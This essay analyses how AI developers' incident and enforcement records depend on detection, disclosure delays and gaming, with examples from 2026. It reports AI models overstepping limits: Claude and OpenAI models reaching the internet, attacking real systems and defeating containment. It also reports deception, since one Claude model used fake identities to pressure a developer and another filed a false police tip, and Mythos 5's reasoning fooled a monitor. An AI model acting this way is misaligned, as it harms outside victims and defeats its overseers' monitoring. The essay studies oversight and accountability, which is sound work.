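Anthropic's reviews show how much an incident count can depend on how hard a company looks. Its first review covered 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The company used AI agents to search because there was so much to read. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, which will investigate independently, it found a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those.

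The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, which is some evidence that few serious cases remained. But four is a small sample. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching all four. The search may also be worse at finding other incidents, because Anthropic already knew what those four looked like when it designed it.

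Further investigation also made the incidents seem worse. In July, Anthropic called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well the models' aims and behaviour match what their developers intend), because it thought the models had mistaken the real systems they attacked for part of the simulation. It withdrew that account after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had explained away strong signs that its targets were real, and it mostly carried on even when researchers made those signs clearer. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness.

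A company that had stopped investigating in July could still offer the milder explanation. Google says Gemini disconnected once it recognised that it had reached real companies. That may be true, but Google has not disclosed which version of Gemini was involved, and outsiders can't compare Gemini's conduct with Claude's in any detail.

More incidents are likely to emerge from the firms that are searching for them. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* repeats a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That report relied on unnamed sources, and the total apparently includes everything from breakouts to models setting up message boards. OpenAI expects its review to take months. The Associated Press timeline, which runs to late October, has no entry for xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral,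 the three developers with failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's index. It would be rash to conclude that their models have behaved better.

### Whom the regulators pursued

On 14 October, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, an FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation, which had begun in the summer. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October and said that people at other AI companies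 had received such demands too, without naming them.

In October, the European Commission asked the same two firms for details of the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The Commission reportedly plans formal proceedings, which could slip from December to January. The AI Act's exemption for some research might cover internal tests, but the sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during that research. No outlet appears to have reported a comparable inquiry into Google or Meta over their breaches.

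This could mean that disclosure attracts enforcement. Anthropic published the most about its incidents, and a regulator can draw on that material when writing a long list of questions. The response to a much smaller incident supports this reading. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. President Trump's new AI task force still condemned what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems, apparently referring to this tip, and announced that all AI companies must report incidents immediately.

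The other reading is that regulators chose the more serious cases. This is enough to explain their interest in OpenAI, whose models had defeated their containment and carried out a long attack that the victim discovered. Anthropic had more incidents than Meta, and by its own account one model kept attacking after it recognised that the target was real. Another Claude model had used fake identities to pressure a real software developer during AISI's test. Google's breaches had been public for almost a month when the FTC sent its subpoenas, so public knowledge of a breach was not enough to prompt a subpoena.

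For Anthropic, the two readings are hard to separate, because much of the evidence that its cases were graver comes from Anthropic. Google may have had an equally troubling transcript that it didn't publish. Politics could also have played a part. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the FTC's focus on the company appears to bear this out. For now, the most reasonable conclusion is that OpenAI would have faced inquiries anyway, while Anthropic's openness probably contributed to the inquiries it faced. The FTC has said that it will send demands to more organisations. If these include Google and Meta, the case that openness is penalised will be weaker.

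The task force's reporting mandate could make records more comparable, since firms would no longer choose what to publish. But a firm can report only the incidents it knows about. Unless someone also requires developers to search for incidents, the mandate will place the greatest burden on those that already do.

### Hospital wards and nuclear reactors

Researchers in other industries have measured how much a safety record can depend on detection and reporting. Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) studied medication errors in eight nursing units at two American hospitals over six months. She also surveyed staff about leadership and teamwork. Units whose nurse managers scored well on coaching and direction tended to have more recorded errors, though she had expected better-run units to make fewer. Recorded rates ranged from roughly 2 to 24 errors per 1,000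 patient-days.

To find out why, Edmondson sent in a second researcher who didn't know the error rates or the survey results. He interviewed staff and ranked the units by how openly they discussed mistakes. The units he judged most open tended to have the highest recorded error rates. In less open units, nurses expected blame and kept errors to themselves. The most likely explanation is that good leadership made people willing to speak up.

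Edmondson studied only eight units and had no independent count of actual errors, so she couldn't show that the open units were safer, or even that they made no more mistakes than the others. Her results do show that someone who ranked the units by recorded errors would have put some of the best-led teams near the bottom.

*The Effect of Local Monitoring on Nuclear Safety and Compliance* (2022), a study of French nuclear power by Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque, comes closer to separating reporting from safety. It examines events that plant operators reported to the national regulator. France's 58 reactors in the study period were nearly identical in design and all run by one company, so differences in technology and ownership matter less than they would elsewhere. Local commissions, which include elected officials and environmental groups, monitor the plants, some more actively than others.

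Bizet and colleagues relied on the fact that some events are much harder to conceal than others. An automatic shutdown is almost impossible to hide, so the number of shutdowns reflects how safely a plant runs. Other events enter the record only if staff notice them and decide that they meet the reporting criteria. The researchers found that local monitoring improved compliance with the duty to report but had no detectable effect on safety care. A plant under closer local scrutiny could therefore report more events while being as safe as before.

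AI developers differ from one another more than French reactors do, and they have no obvious equivalent of the automatic shutdown. The nearest might be a service outage or a breach that the victim announces. Comparing developers only on such events would remove some of the advantage a developer gains by not looking for problems, but there have been too few so far to rank developers.

### Estimating what inspectors miss

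A clean inspection report can mean either that a plant complied with the rules or that the inspector missed a violation. The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a statistical method for this problem, called detection-controlled estimation, which estimates the chance of a violation and the chance of detection together. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989) applied it to more than 1,000 inspections of American commercial reactors.

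Let *F* be the probability that a plant is in violation, which depends on characteristics of the plant, *x*. Let *G* be the probability that an inspector detects a violation if there is one, which depends on characteristics of the inspection, *z*, such as who carried it out. A report of a violation requires both, so its probability is *F* × *G*. The probability of a clean report is everything else, 1 − *FG*. The likelihood of the whole set of reports is then

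L = ∏ F(xᵢβ) G(zᵢγ) × ∏ [1 − F(xᵢβ) G(zᵢγ)]

The first product covers the inspections that reported a violation, and the second covers those that reported none. The weights β and γ measure how strongly each characteristic affects violation and detection. The researcher chooses the values that make the observed reports most probable.

Suppose inspector Jones reports violations on 30% of visits to plant A and 15% of visits to plant B, while inspector Smith reports them on 15% and 7.5%. Jones finds twice as many as Smith at both plants, which suggests that Jones is twice as good at detecting them. Both inspectors find twice as many at A as at B, which suggests that A breaks the rules twice as often. Someone who had only Smith's reports on A and Jones's on B would see 15% at each and think the plants equally compliant.

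These conclusions depend on several assumptions:

- Inspectors never report a violation that did not occur.
- At least one factor affects detection without affecting compliance. The inspector's identity can serve, but not if a plant tidies up when it knows that Jones is coming.
- Once the model has taken the measured characteristics into account, violations are no easier or harder to detect at the plants most likely to commit them. This fails if the agency sends its best inspectors to plants it distrusts for reasons missing from the data. More elaborate versions can allow for some dependence.
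- The curves *F* and *G* have roughly the mathematical shape that the researcher gives them.

The shape of the curves matters most when estimating the total number of violations. In the example, plant A might be in violation 60% of the time, with Jones detecting half of the cases, or 40% of the time, with Jones detecting three-quarters. Both give a detected violation rate of 30%, and the figures for Smith and plant B fit either version. So the comparison between plants is more reliable than any estimate of how many violations the inspectors missed in total.

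Feinstein found that reactor inspectors missed many violations and that their detection rates varied widely. A reactor's official record therefore depended partly on who had inspected it, and anyone who compared plants by their violation counts without accounting for this would have misjudged some of them.

Nobody could yet apply this method reliably to AI developers. It requires many inspections, with different inspectors examining the same firms and the same inspectors examining different ones. METR, AISI and companies like Irregular could eventually provide similar data if they published the inspections that found no problems as well as those that did.

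The assumption that failure and detection are unrelated may be less likely to hold for AI than for reactors. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July. They caught two but missed the incident that worried the company most, which involved Mythos 5, because the model's argument that it was in a simulation also convinced the monitor.

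## Delay between a failure and its public record

Even a detected failure can take years to become a settled finding in a firm's enforcement record. By then the firm may have replaced the model, the policy and many of the staff involved. Its most recent failures, which are the best guide to how it works now, are largely missing from the record because they are unresolved.

### Who controls the delays

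The firm has the most influence over how long a failure goes unnoticed, since it can monitor its systems and read its logs. Anthropic, for example, found its January 2026 incident only in August. Disclosure is also mostly up to the firm, unless a victim or journalist publishes first. Once the facts are public, a regulator or plaintiff decides when to bring a case. The authority or court mainly determines how long the case takes, although the firm can slow it by answering questions late. The losing side decides whether to appeal, and the higher court sets the pace of the appeal.

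A long delay before a firm discovers or discloses a failure is evidence about the firm's diligence, but a long investigation mostly reflects the regulator's workload and rules.

The time limits on regulators can be very loose. IMG Press' *La Cassazione rafforza i poteri del Garante privacy* (2026) summarises three recent rulings by Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, on the time limits for the country's data protection authority, the Garante. The Garante must notify a firm of the charges within 120 days of definitively establishing a violation. Before that, it has no fixed deadline but must avoid unjustified delay. It also has no separate deadline for the final decision. The outer limit is five years from the violation. In one of the cases, a publisher fined €2,000 argued that the Garante had missed the one-year deadline for deciding a complaint. According to NT+ Diritto's *Privacy,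 il termine annuale sul reclamo non fa decadere il potere sanzionatorio*, the court replied that this deadline protects the person who complained, and that missing it doesn't end the power to fine.

Some cases take more than five years to start. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint about Meta on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR came into force. An EU court ruled in January 2025 that the Irish authority had to investigate it, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

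### The ChatGPT case in days

On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. The dates below come from the decision imposing the fine, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), and from the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026). The date of the announcement comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*.

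| Date | Event | Days since previous row | Some OpenAI models released in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2023 | OpenAI finds and fixes the bug | – | (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in use) |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI tells affected users, a day after telling the Irish authority | 4 | None |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante issues an emergency order restricting ChatGPT | 6 | None |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante notifies OpenAI of the charges | 302 | GPT-4 Turbo |
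| 2 November 2024 | The Garante decides on a €15 million fine | 281 | GPT-4o, o1-preview |
| 20 December 2024 | The Garante announces the fine | 48 | o1 |
| 21 March 2025 | The Rome court suspends the fine | 91 | o3-mini, GPT-4.5 |
| 18 March 2026 | The Rome court annuls the fine | 362 | o3, GPT-5 |

The court's reasons became public on 28 May 2026, another 71 days later and 1,165 days after the breach.

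By its own account, OpenAI needed less than a day to find and fix the bug and four days to tell the people affected. These short delays were the ones it controlled most directly. OpenAI spent 135 of the 593 days between the breach and the fine preparing written answers, with 45 days for each of two information requests and 45 for the charges. The Garante waited 140 days after the first answers before sending its second request, although for part of that time the two sides were also corresponding about age checks and a publicity campaign. After OpenAI's final hearing, the Garante took 205 days to decide.

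The Garante mostly judged OpenAI's conduct as it stood on 30 March 2023. Within a month, OpenAI told the authority that it had published a notice about training data, given users a way to opt out and started asking their age. So the fine announced in December 2024 largely concerned a version of the service that OpenAI had changed about 20 months earlier. One charge concerned later conduct, because the Garante concluded that OpenAI hadn't properly carried out a public information campaign the authority had ordered for May 2023.

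By the time of the annulment in the Italian case, ChatGPT no longer offered either of the models it used when the breach occurred. GPT-4o, the model at the centre of several lawsuits over deaths, came out while the Italian case was pending and was not part of it.

The Garante took about as long to fine Character.AI. Diritto.it's *Character.AI, multa del Garante per i dati dei minori* dates the start of that investigation to November 2024, about 20 months before the fine of July 2026. This time, according to Il Post's *Il Garante della privacy ha multato il chatbot Character.AI* (2026), the Garante acknowledged improvements the company had made during the investigation, judged them insufficient and allowed 120 days for more. That makes the decision better evidence of Character.AI's current practices than the OpenAI decision was of OpenAI's when it came out.

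### What the annulment left undecided

The Rome court annulled OpenAI's fine because it decided that the Garante was the wrong authority. Under the GDPR, if a company has a single establishment in the EU, that country's authority leads on cross-border cases. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante had notified the charges. The Garante had sent Ireland only the continuing violations, arguing that it could keep those that had already ended. The judge rejected that distinction and held that any case still open on 15 February should have moved to Ireland.

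The delay therefore affected the outcome as well as the date. If the Garante had decided before Ireland's recognition, OpenAI could not have won on this ground. Companies can also plan around such a rule by choosing where and when to set up in Europe.

The judge did not examine OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal, which included whether the company had a legal basis for training on personal data, whether it should have checked users' ages and whether the fine was too high. Some early coverage did not reflect this. Assodigitale's *Tribunale Roma blocca maxi sanzione Garante Privacy contro OpenAI* reported that the court had found the charges unfounded or insufficiently proved. Wilson Sonsini (WSGR), a law firm that represented OpenAI, announced the win in March without mentioning jurisdiction.

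It is unclear whether anyone will ever rule on the conduct. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the charges. In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), Christakis and Monga doubt that it can, because OpenAI had no Irish establishment when it launched ChatGPT. If they are right, the judgment has left no authority competent to rule on the launch period.

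Neither the fine nor its annulment settles how careful OpenAI was. The Garante heard the company's answers before reaching its findings, but no court has tested those findings. They are stronger evidence than an ordinary complaint but weaker than findings upheld on appeal.

Some of the facts in the file came from OpenAI and don't depend on who had jurisdiction. The company said it began documenting its legal assessment of training on users' conversations on 11 January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and finished a first draft on 24 February. It argued that it had launched ChatGPT as a research preview and that the GDPR applied only once Europeans began using it as a service. Even if that is legally correct, writing the assessment after release is modest evidence that OpenAI was not thinking far ahead about privacy. The charge over the breach is weaker evidence. OpenAI had reported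 the breach to the Irish authority instead of the Italian one and published an account on its website, so it was not hiding the breach.

The case may not be over. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) explains that the losing side can't bring an ordinary appeal against a judgment of this kind, so the only remaining route is the Court of Cassation. In March, the Garante had not decided whether to take the case there, and no outlet appears to have reported an appeal by early December. Italian procedure normally allows at most six months from a judgment's publication, not counting August, so the deadline has either passed or is about to.

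An appeal would probably add more than a year. In one privacy case, the Corte di Cassazione (2026) held its hearing almost 31 months after the lower court's judgment. In another, from the same Rome court as OpenAI's case, it took nearly 14 months. Similar intervals after the Rome judgment would put a hearing in OpenAI's case between mid-2027 and late 2028.

### Why recent years look clean

A list of fines compiled in 2026 can't include a fine that a regulator will impose in 2028 for a failure in the summer of 2026. Statisticians call such data right-censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event of interest happened. If a case over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face took as long as the Italian one, the fine would come in early 2028 and the first appeal would end in mid-2029.

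ChatGPT's launch shows that an empty record can be misleading. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany also opened investigations in spring 2023. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, none had published a final decision by March 2026, and the Rome judgment mentions that other authorities had passed their files to Ireland. Europe therefore has no standing GDPR decision on the launch, even though several regulators suspected violations at the time.

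Suppose 10% of failures become public by the end of the year they happen, 40% by the end of the next year, and 60%, 80% and 100% by the ends of the three years after that. One firm fails 40 times a year for three years and then reforms, which cuts its failures to 10 a year. Another fails 10 times a year for four years and then 40 times in the fifth. An observer looks at both firms' public records at the end of year 5.

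| Year of failure | Share public by end of year 5 | Reformed firm: failures | Reformed firm: public | Worsened firm: failures | Worsened firm: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 80% | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 60% | 40 | 24 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 40% | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 10% | 10 | 1 | 40 | 4 |
| Total | | 140 | 101 | 80 | 32 |

The reformed firm has about three times as many public records as the worsened firm, although the worsened firm now fails four times as often. Following the news more closely would not help, because most of the records that appear during year 5 are about old failures. That year, 28 new records concern the reformed firm and 13 the worsened one.

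The observer can correct for this by sorting records by the date of the failure and dividing each year's count by the share of that year's failures that should be public by now. For year 5, that gives 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 failures at the reformed firm and 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 at the worsened one, which are the true figures. Insurers make a similar correction for accidents that have happened but have not yet led to a claim.

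Real counts would be noisier. If chance alone determines which failures come out early, four public records in year 5 are compatible with about 11 to 102 failures, and one record with up to about 56. These ranges overlap, so the correction would show that the ranking for year 5 is unreliable but would not produce a reliable new one.

An observer who averages only the finished cases will underestimate the delay, because the slowest cases are still open. If five of ten cases ended after two years and the other five are still open after four, the finished cases average two years, but the true average for all ten must be more than three. Standard methods for survival data avoid this error by treating each open case's current age as the minimum length of its delay.

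Delays also differ between firms, which is harder to correct for. Suppose the worsened firm is slow to find and disclose its failures, so that only 2.5% of them become public in the first year. It would then have one record for year 5, the same as the reformed firm, and a correction based on the industry's average delay would make the two look equally good.

Censoring also weakens the already weak evidence from a year without a record. In the earlier example of a careful firm and a careless one, such a year lowered the probability of carelessness from 50% to 49%. If only a tenth of the records appear within the year, the probability falls only to 49.9%.

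### Annulled and contested fines

Courts may annul a fine after a regulator announces it. PPC Land, citing data compiled by Alliance Risk, reports that European regulators have announced €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since May 2018, and that courts have annulled, or companies are contesting, about €2.8 billion (39%) of this. PPC Land misstates this share in a heading that says 40% of the total "never existed", since the share includes fines that are still being contested.

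A contested fine may well survive. The two fines annulled in March 2026, Amazon's €746 million and OpenAI's €15 million, total about 11% of the €7.1 billion. Meta's €1.2 billion fine, which is still under appeal, would account for 43% of the €2.8 billion if the compilers included it. A few very large cases can therefore make up most of such a figure, so it is a poor guide to how often ordinary fines are overturned.

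PPC Land also cites noyb's claim that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it nominally imposed on major companies. Unfinished appeals lower that figure too, since billions of euros in fines were still before the courts.

A dataset should keep an annulled penalty and change its status. Deleting the entry would remove the record of the investigation, while leaving it unchanged would wrongly suggest that the regulator received €15 million. OpenAI lodged a guarantee for the full amount when the court suspended the fine, and the judgment cancelled the guarantee. Anyone who builds a dataset from regulators' websites could accidentally omit the case, because the Garante removed the decision from its site after the suspension. One online tracker handles this well in its entry *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*, which keeps the original amount, carries the label "Annulled" and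 explains that the court did not find the practices lawful.

For research on diligence, the entry should also include the dates of the conduct, the decision and the annulment, along with the amount now in force and, most importantly, the reason for the reversal. The decision against OpenAI was annulled on jurisdictional grounds, which leaves unresolved whether its conduct was unlawful. In Amazon's case, the violations largely stand, so they still count as evidence, but carelessness has not been proven. If a court finds that the conduct was lawful or never happened, the record should stop counting against the firm.

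### When an old record still matters

How much an old record reveals depends on how quickly the firm changes. Suppose a record raised the probability of carelessness from 50% to 75% at the time, and that each year there is a chance *c* that the firm changes so much that the record no longer applies. After *t* years the probability is

50% + 25% × (1 − c)ᵗ

The ChatGPT breach was almost exactly three years old when the Rome court ruled. A record of that age still supports a probability of 63% if *c* is 20%, but only 53% if *c* is 50%, in which case it has lost nearly all its value as evidence.

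Records about a privacy notice or a model go out of date quickly, because a developer can rewrite the notice in a week and replace the model in months. Leadership, ownership and commercial pressure usually change more slowly. Sam Altman, for example, led OpenAI at the time of the breach and was still its chief executive when Florida sued in June 2026. A finding that executives had overruled safety staff would therefore still be relevant after several years, unlike a finding about one faulty software library.

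American doctors' past malpractice claims predicted further ones, which suggests that some differences between doctors persist. But a doctor remains the same person with the same training, whereas AI developers have grown and reorganised so fast that their records probably lose predictive value sooner. Nobody appears to have measured how much sooner.

An old record gains value if a newer one, about a different product, points to the same weakness. The Garante objected in 2023 that ChatGPT had no way of checking users' ages, and in October 2026 eight American states alleged that it was harming young people. If those states prove their case, the Italian findings will look like an early sign of a lasting problem, despite the annulment. A more direct check may come sooner for Character.AI. The Garante's 120-day deadline for better age checks passed around the start of November, and a report on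 whether the company made the changes would be more current evidence than the fine.

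## How firms can improve their record without becoming safer

A developer can shorten its enforcement record by reducing its failures or by gaming, which means improving the record without reducing the risks behind it. In the formula for expected records, safety improvements lower the failure rate, while gaming lowers the share of failures that outsiders discover or pursue, or the number that count as violations.

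Legal self-defence also leaves the risks unchanged, but a firm that contests a claim on its merits isn't gaming its record. Getting a baseless complaint dismissed makes the record more accurate. Outsiders often can't tell self-defence from gaming. For example, a developer might settle a lawsuit to hide an embarrassing email or to spare a family a trial. Most of the cases below show how a firm's conduct affected its record, but not the firm's motives.

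### Rewarding the measured task

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once officials rely on them for control. He was referring to relationships between the money supply and other variables, which broke down when the Bank tried to use them to guide policy. His observation, now known as Goodhart's law, also applies to enforcement records. If insurers use a firm's record to set prices and regulators use it to choose whom to inspect, the firm has a reason to spend money on improving the record itself.

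Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled one way this happens in 1991. An agent divides effort between two tasks, *t₁* and *t₂*, at a private cost *C*. The principal wants both done but can measure only the first, and pays α for each unit of it. The agent then chooses effort so that

∂C/∂t₁ = α and ∂C/∂t₂ = 0

The agent works on the measured task until the reward for one more unit no longer outweighs the extra effort. The unmeasured task earns nothing, so the agent does only as much of it as they would do willingly. If the two tasks compete for the same time, a higher reward rate α for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. When the unmeasured task matters enough, the principal may do best to offer no reward for the measured one. Holmström and Milgrom's best-known example is a teacher who is paid by test scores and neglects what the test leaves out.

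Suppose a developer has ten safety staff, who can either search its models for dangerous behaviour or handle regulatory paperwork. If nobody searches, the chance of a serious failure is 30% a year, and each person who searches cuts it by a tenth. If nobody does paperwork, the firm can expect ten fines a year for late or incomplete filings, and each person who does it cuts them by a fifth. A serious failure would cost the firm $100 million. The firm assigns its staff to minimise its total expected cost.

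| Fine per breach | Staff searching | Staff on paperwork | Expected fines a year | Chance of a serious failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 8 | 2 | 6.4 | 13% |
| $5 million | 3 | 7 | 2.1 | 22% |

Larger fines cut the number of breaches by two-thirds but make a serious failure much more likely. The firm has hidden nothing, and its filings have improved. If a serious failure also cost the firm five times as much, it would go back to having eight people search and two do paperwork. But regulators can't easily penalise failures that are rare or hidden.

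The example assumes that the firm can't hire more staff and that doing one task doesn't help with the other. If the paperwork makes engineers run tests they would otherwise skip, larger fines can improve both the firm's record and its safety.

### Fewer entries for the same failures

A record will be shorter if the law counts fewer events as incidents. The July attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, has called that gap a mistake, according to Pho. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and made assessments of the risks from internal use confidential. Industry groups opposed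 the bill and Anthropic supported it, but the committee did not link any amendment to a particular company.

OpenAI also opposed SB 53, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked the state in August to make the law tougher. A firm that cared only about its record would have little reason to ask for that, although OpenAI gave up less by asking after its worst incident was public.

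Firms can also interpret their own rules narrowly. Gallagher describes an example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks developers' safety policies. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, saying that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

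A later xAI model scored 49%, just under the limit. That could reflect greater honesty, tuning to the test or luck, and we can't tell which from one score. If many models scored just below their developers' limits, tuning would be the most likely explanation.

The other example is Google, which promises to run new risk evaluations when an update materially improves a model's performance. In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied because Deep Think ran on that model, and later said it had also run further evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along.

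Some firms leave less evidence for a court to find. General Motors took about a decade to recall cars with an ignition switch that could slip and disable the airbags, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. Anton Valukas, a lawyer hired by GM's board, reported in 2014 that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. A company presentation had told staff to avoid words such as "defect" in writing. These practices can make a firm less safe, because its engineers need clear records to notice a pattern of failures.

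Google is the best-documented example of an AI developer limiting the written evidence available to courts. In his August 2024 ruling on the company's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta criticised it for letting internal chats auto-delete after 24 hours and for training staff to copy lawyers into sensitive emails, but he did not impose sanctions. The case was about competition, so it doesn't show whether Google's AI safety staff also avoid writing things down.

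Confidential settlements keep evidence from the public. GM confidentially settled lawsuits over its ignition switch before the recall, so other drivers could not learn from them. Character.AI's settlement with the families likewise kept the terms and most of the evidence private.

Arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court, can keep nearly all of a case out of public view. A mother told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Character.AI had pushed her claim into arbitration under terms her son had accepted at 15. Companies may prefer arbitration because it is quicker and cheaper, but it is still unlikely to produce a public finding about how careful the developer was.

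A firm can also choose where to be regulated. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber self-driving cars because the company had refused to apply for a testing permit. The permit would have obliged Uber to report crashes and each time a human driver had to take over. Uber argued that cars with a human supervisor didn't need the permit, and moved its tests to Arizona, which required no such reports. In March 2018 one of its cars killed a pedestrian there. Before then, public test reports would have contained little about Uber, however well or badly its cars were performing. OpenAI's choice of Ireland as its European base later led to the annulment of its Italian fine, but there is no evidence that it chose Ireland for that purpose.

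### Promises that developers write themselves

A developer can reduce its risk of breaking safety commitments by making fewer of them. This matters especially under SB 53, which holds large developers to frameworks they write themselves. The law requires each framework to cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds, outside assessments and the security of model weights, but leaves nearly all of the content to the developer. The developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

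Suppose one developer makes 20 promises that outsiders can check, and has a 95% chance of keeping each one when it releases a model. Another makes two such promises and has an 80% chance of keeping each. If the outcomes are independent, the first developer has a 64% chance of breaking at least one promise, compared with 36% for the second, even though the first is more likely to keep any given promise.

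Developers can also improve their record by making vaguer promises. If two developers each test a model for three weeks, the one that promised four weeks has broken its word, while the one that promised "appropriate" testing probably has not.

The Midas Project's first complaint under SB 53, in February 2026, centred on the wording of OpenAI's own policy. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project thought this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place. The measures described in OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, such as training the model to refuse malicious requests and monitoring for suspicious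 traffic, mainly address misuse by customers.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It interpreted its own wording as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown in tests. But it called that wording "ambiguous" and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy.

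Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, thought the wording was clear. Neither Encode nor the Midas Project is neutral, since both campaign for stricter rules and OpenAI had subpoenaed both in 2025 during its litigation with Elon Musk. According to Gallagher, two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, agreed with Calvin about the wording.

The Hugging Face attack made it harder for OpenAI to give the same answer about later models, because the models involved had worked on their own for days. It also raised the question of whether they had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that OpenAI did not answer this directly. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the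 Midas Project, thought the models met the threshold on a plain reading, but conceded that its mention of exploits "of all severity levels" left room for dispute.

The September 2026 complaint concerns a more precise promise. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, in which it promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

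OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. But the Midas Project pointed out that this older framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that the July attack had just demonstrated. The missing tiers don't prove that OpenAI failed to assess that danger internally, but its promise let outsiders notice the gap. If OpenAI had promised only to "consider" loss of control, the Midas Project would have had much weaker grounds for complaint.

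Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, SB 53's usual maximum. OpenAI could owe up to $3 million if each of the three releases counts as one violation, or up to $12 million if every missing category counts separately. Even the larger sum is tiny for a company that Gallagher says is valued at $730 billion.

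No outlet appears to have reported any action by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on either complaint by early December. In February his office would not say whether it was investigating. He did open a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

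In the lawsuit that followed in November, which rests on older laws, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were misleading. A broken promise can therefore be costly even if nobody enforces SB 53. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The state would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53.

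### Weakened pledges

Anthropic has made the clearest retreat from an earlier pledge. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause development if a model became dangerously capable before the necessary safeguards were ready. Gallagher reports that version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment.

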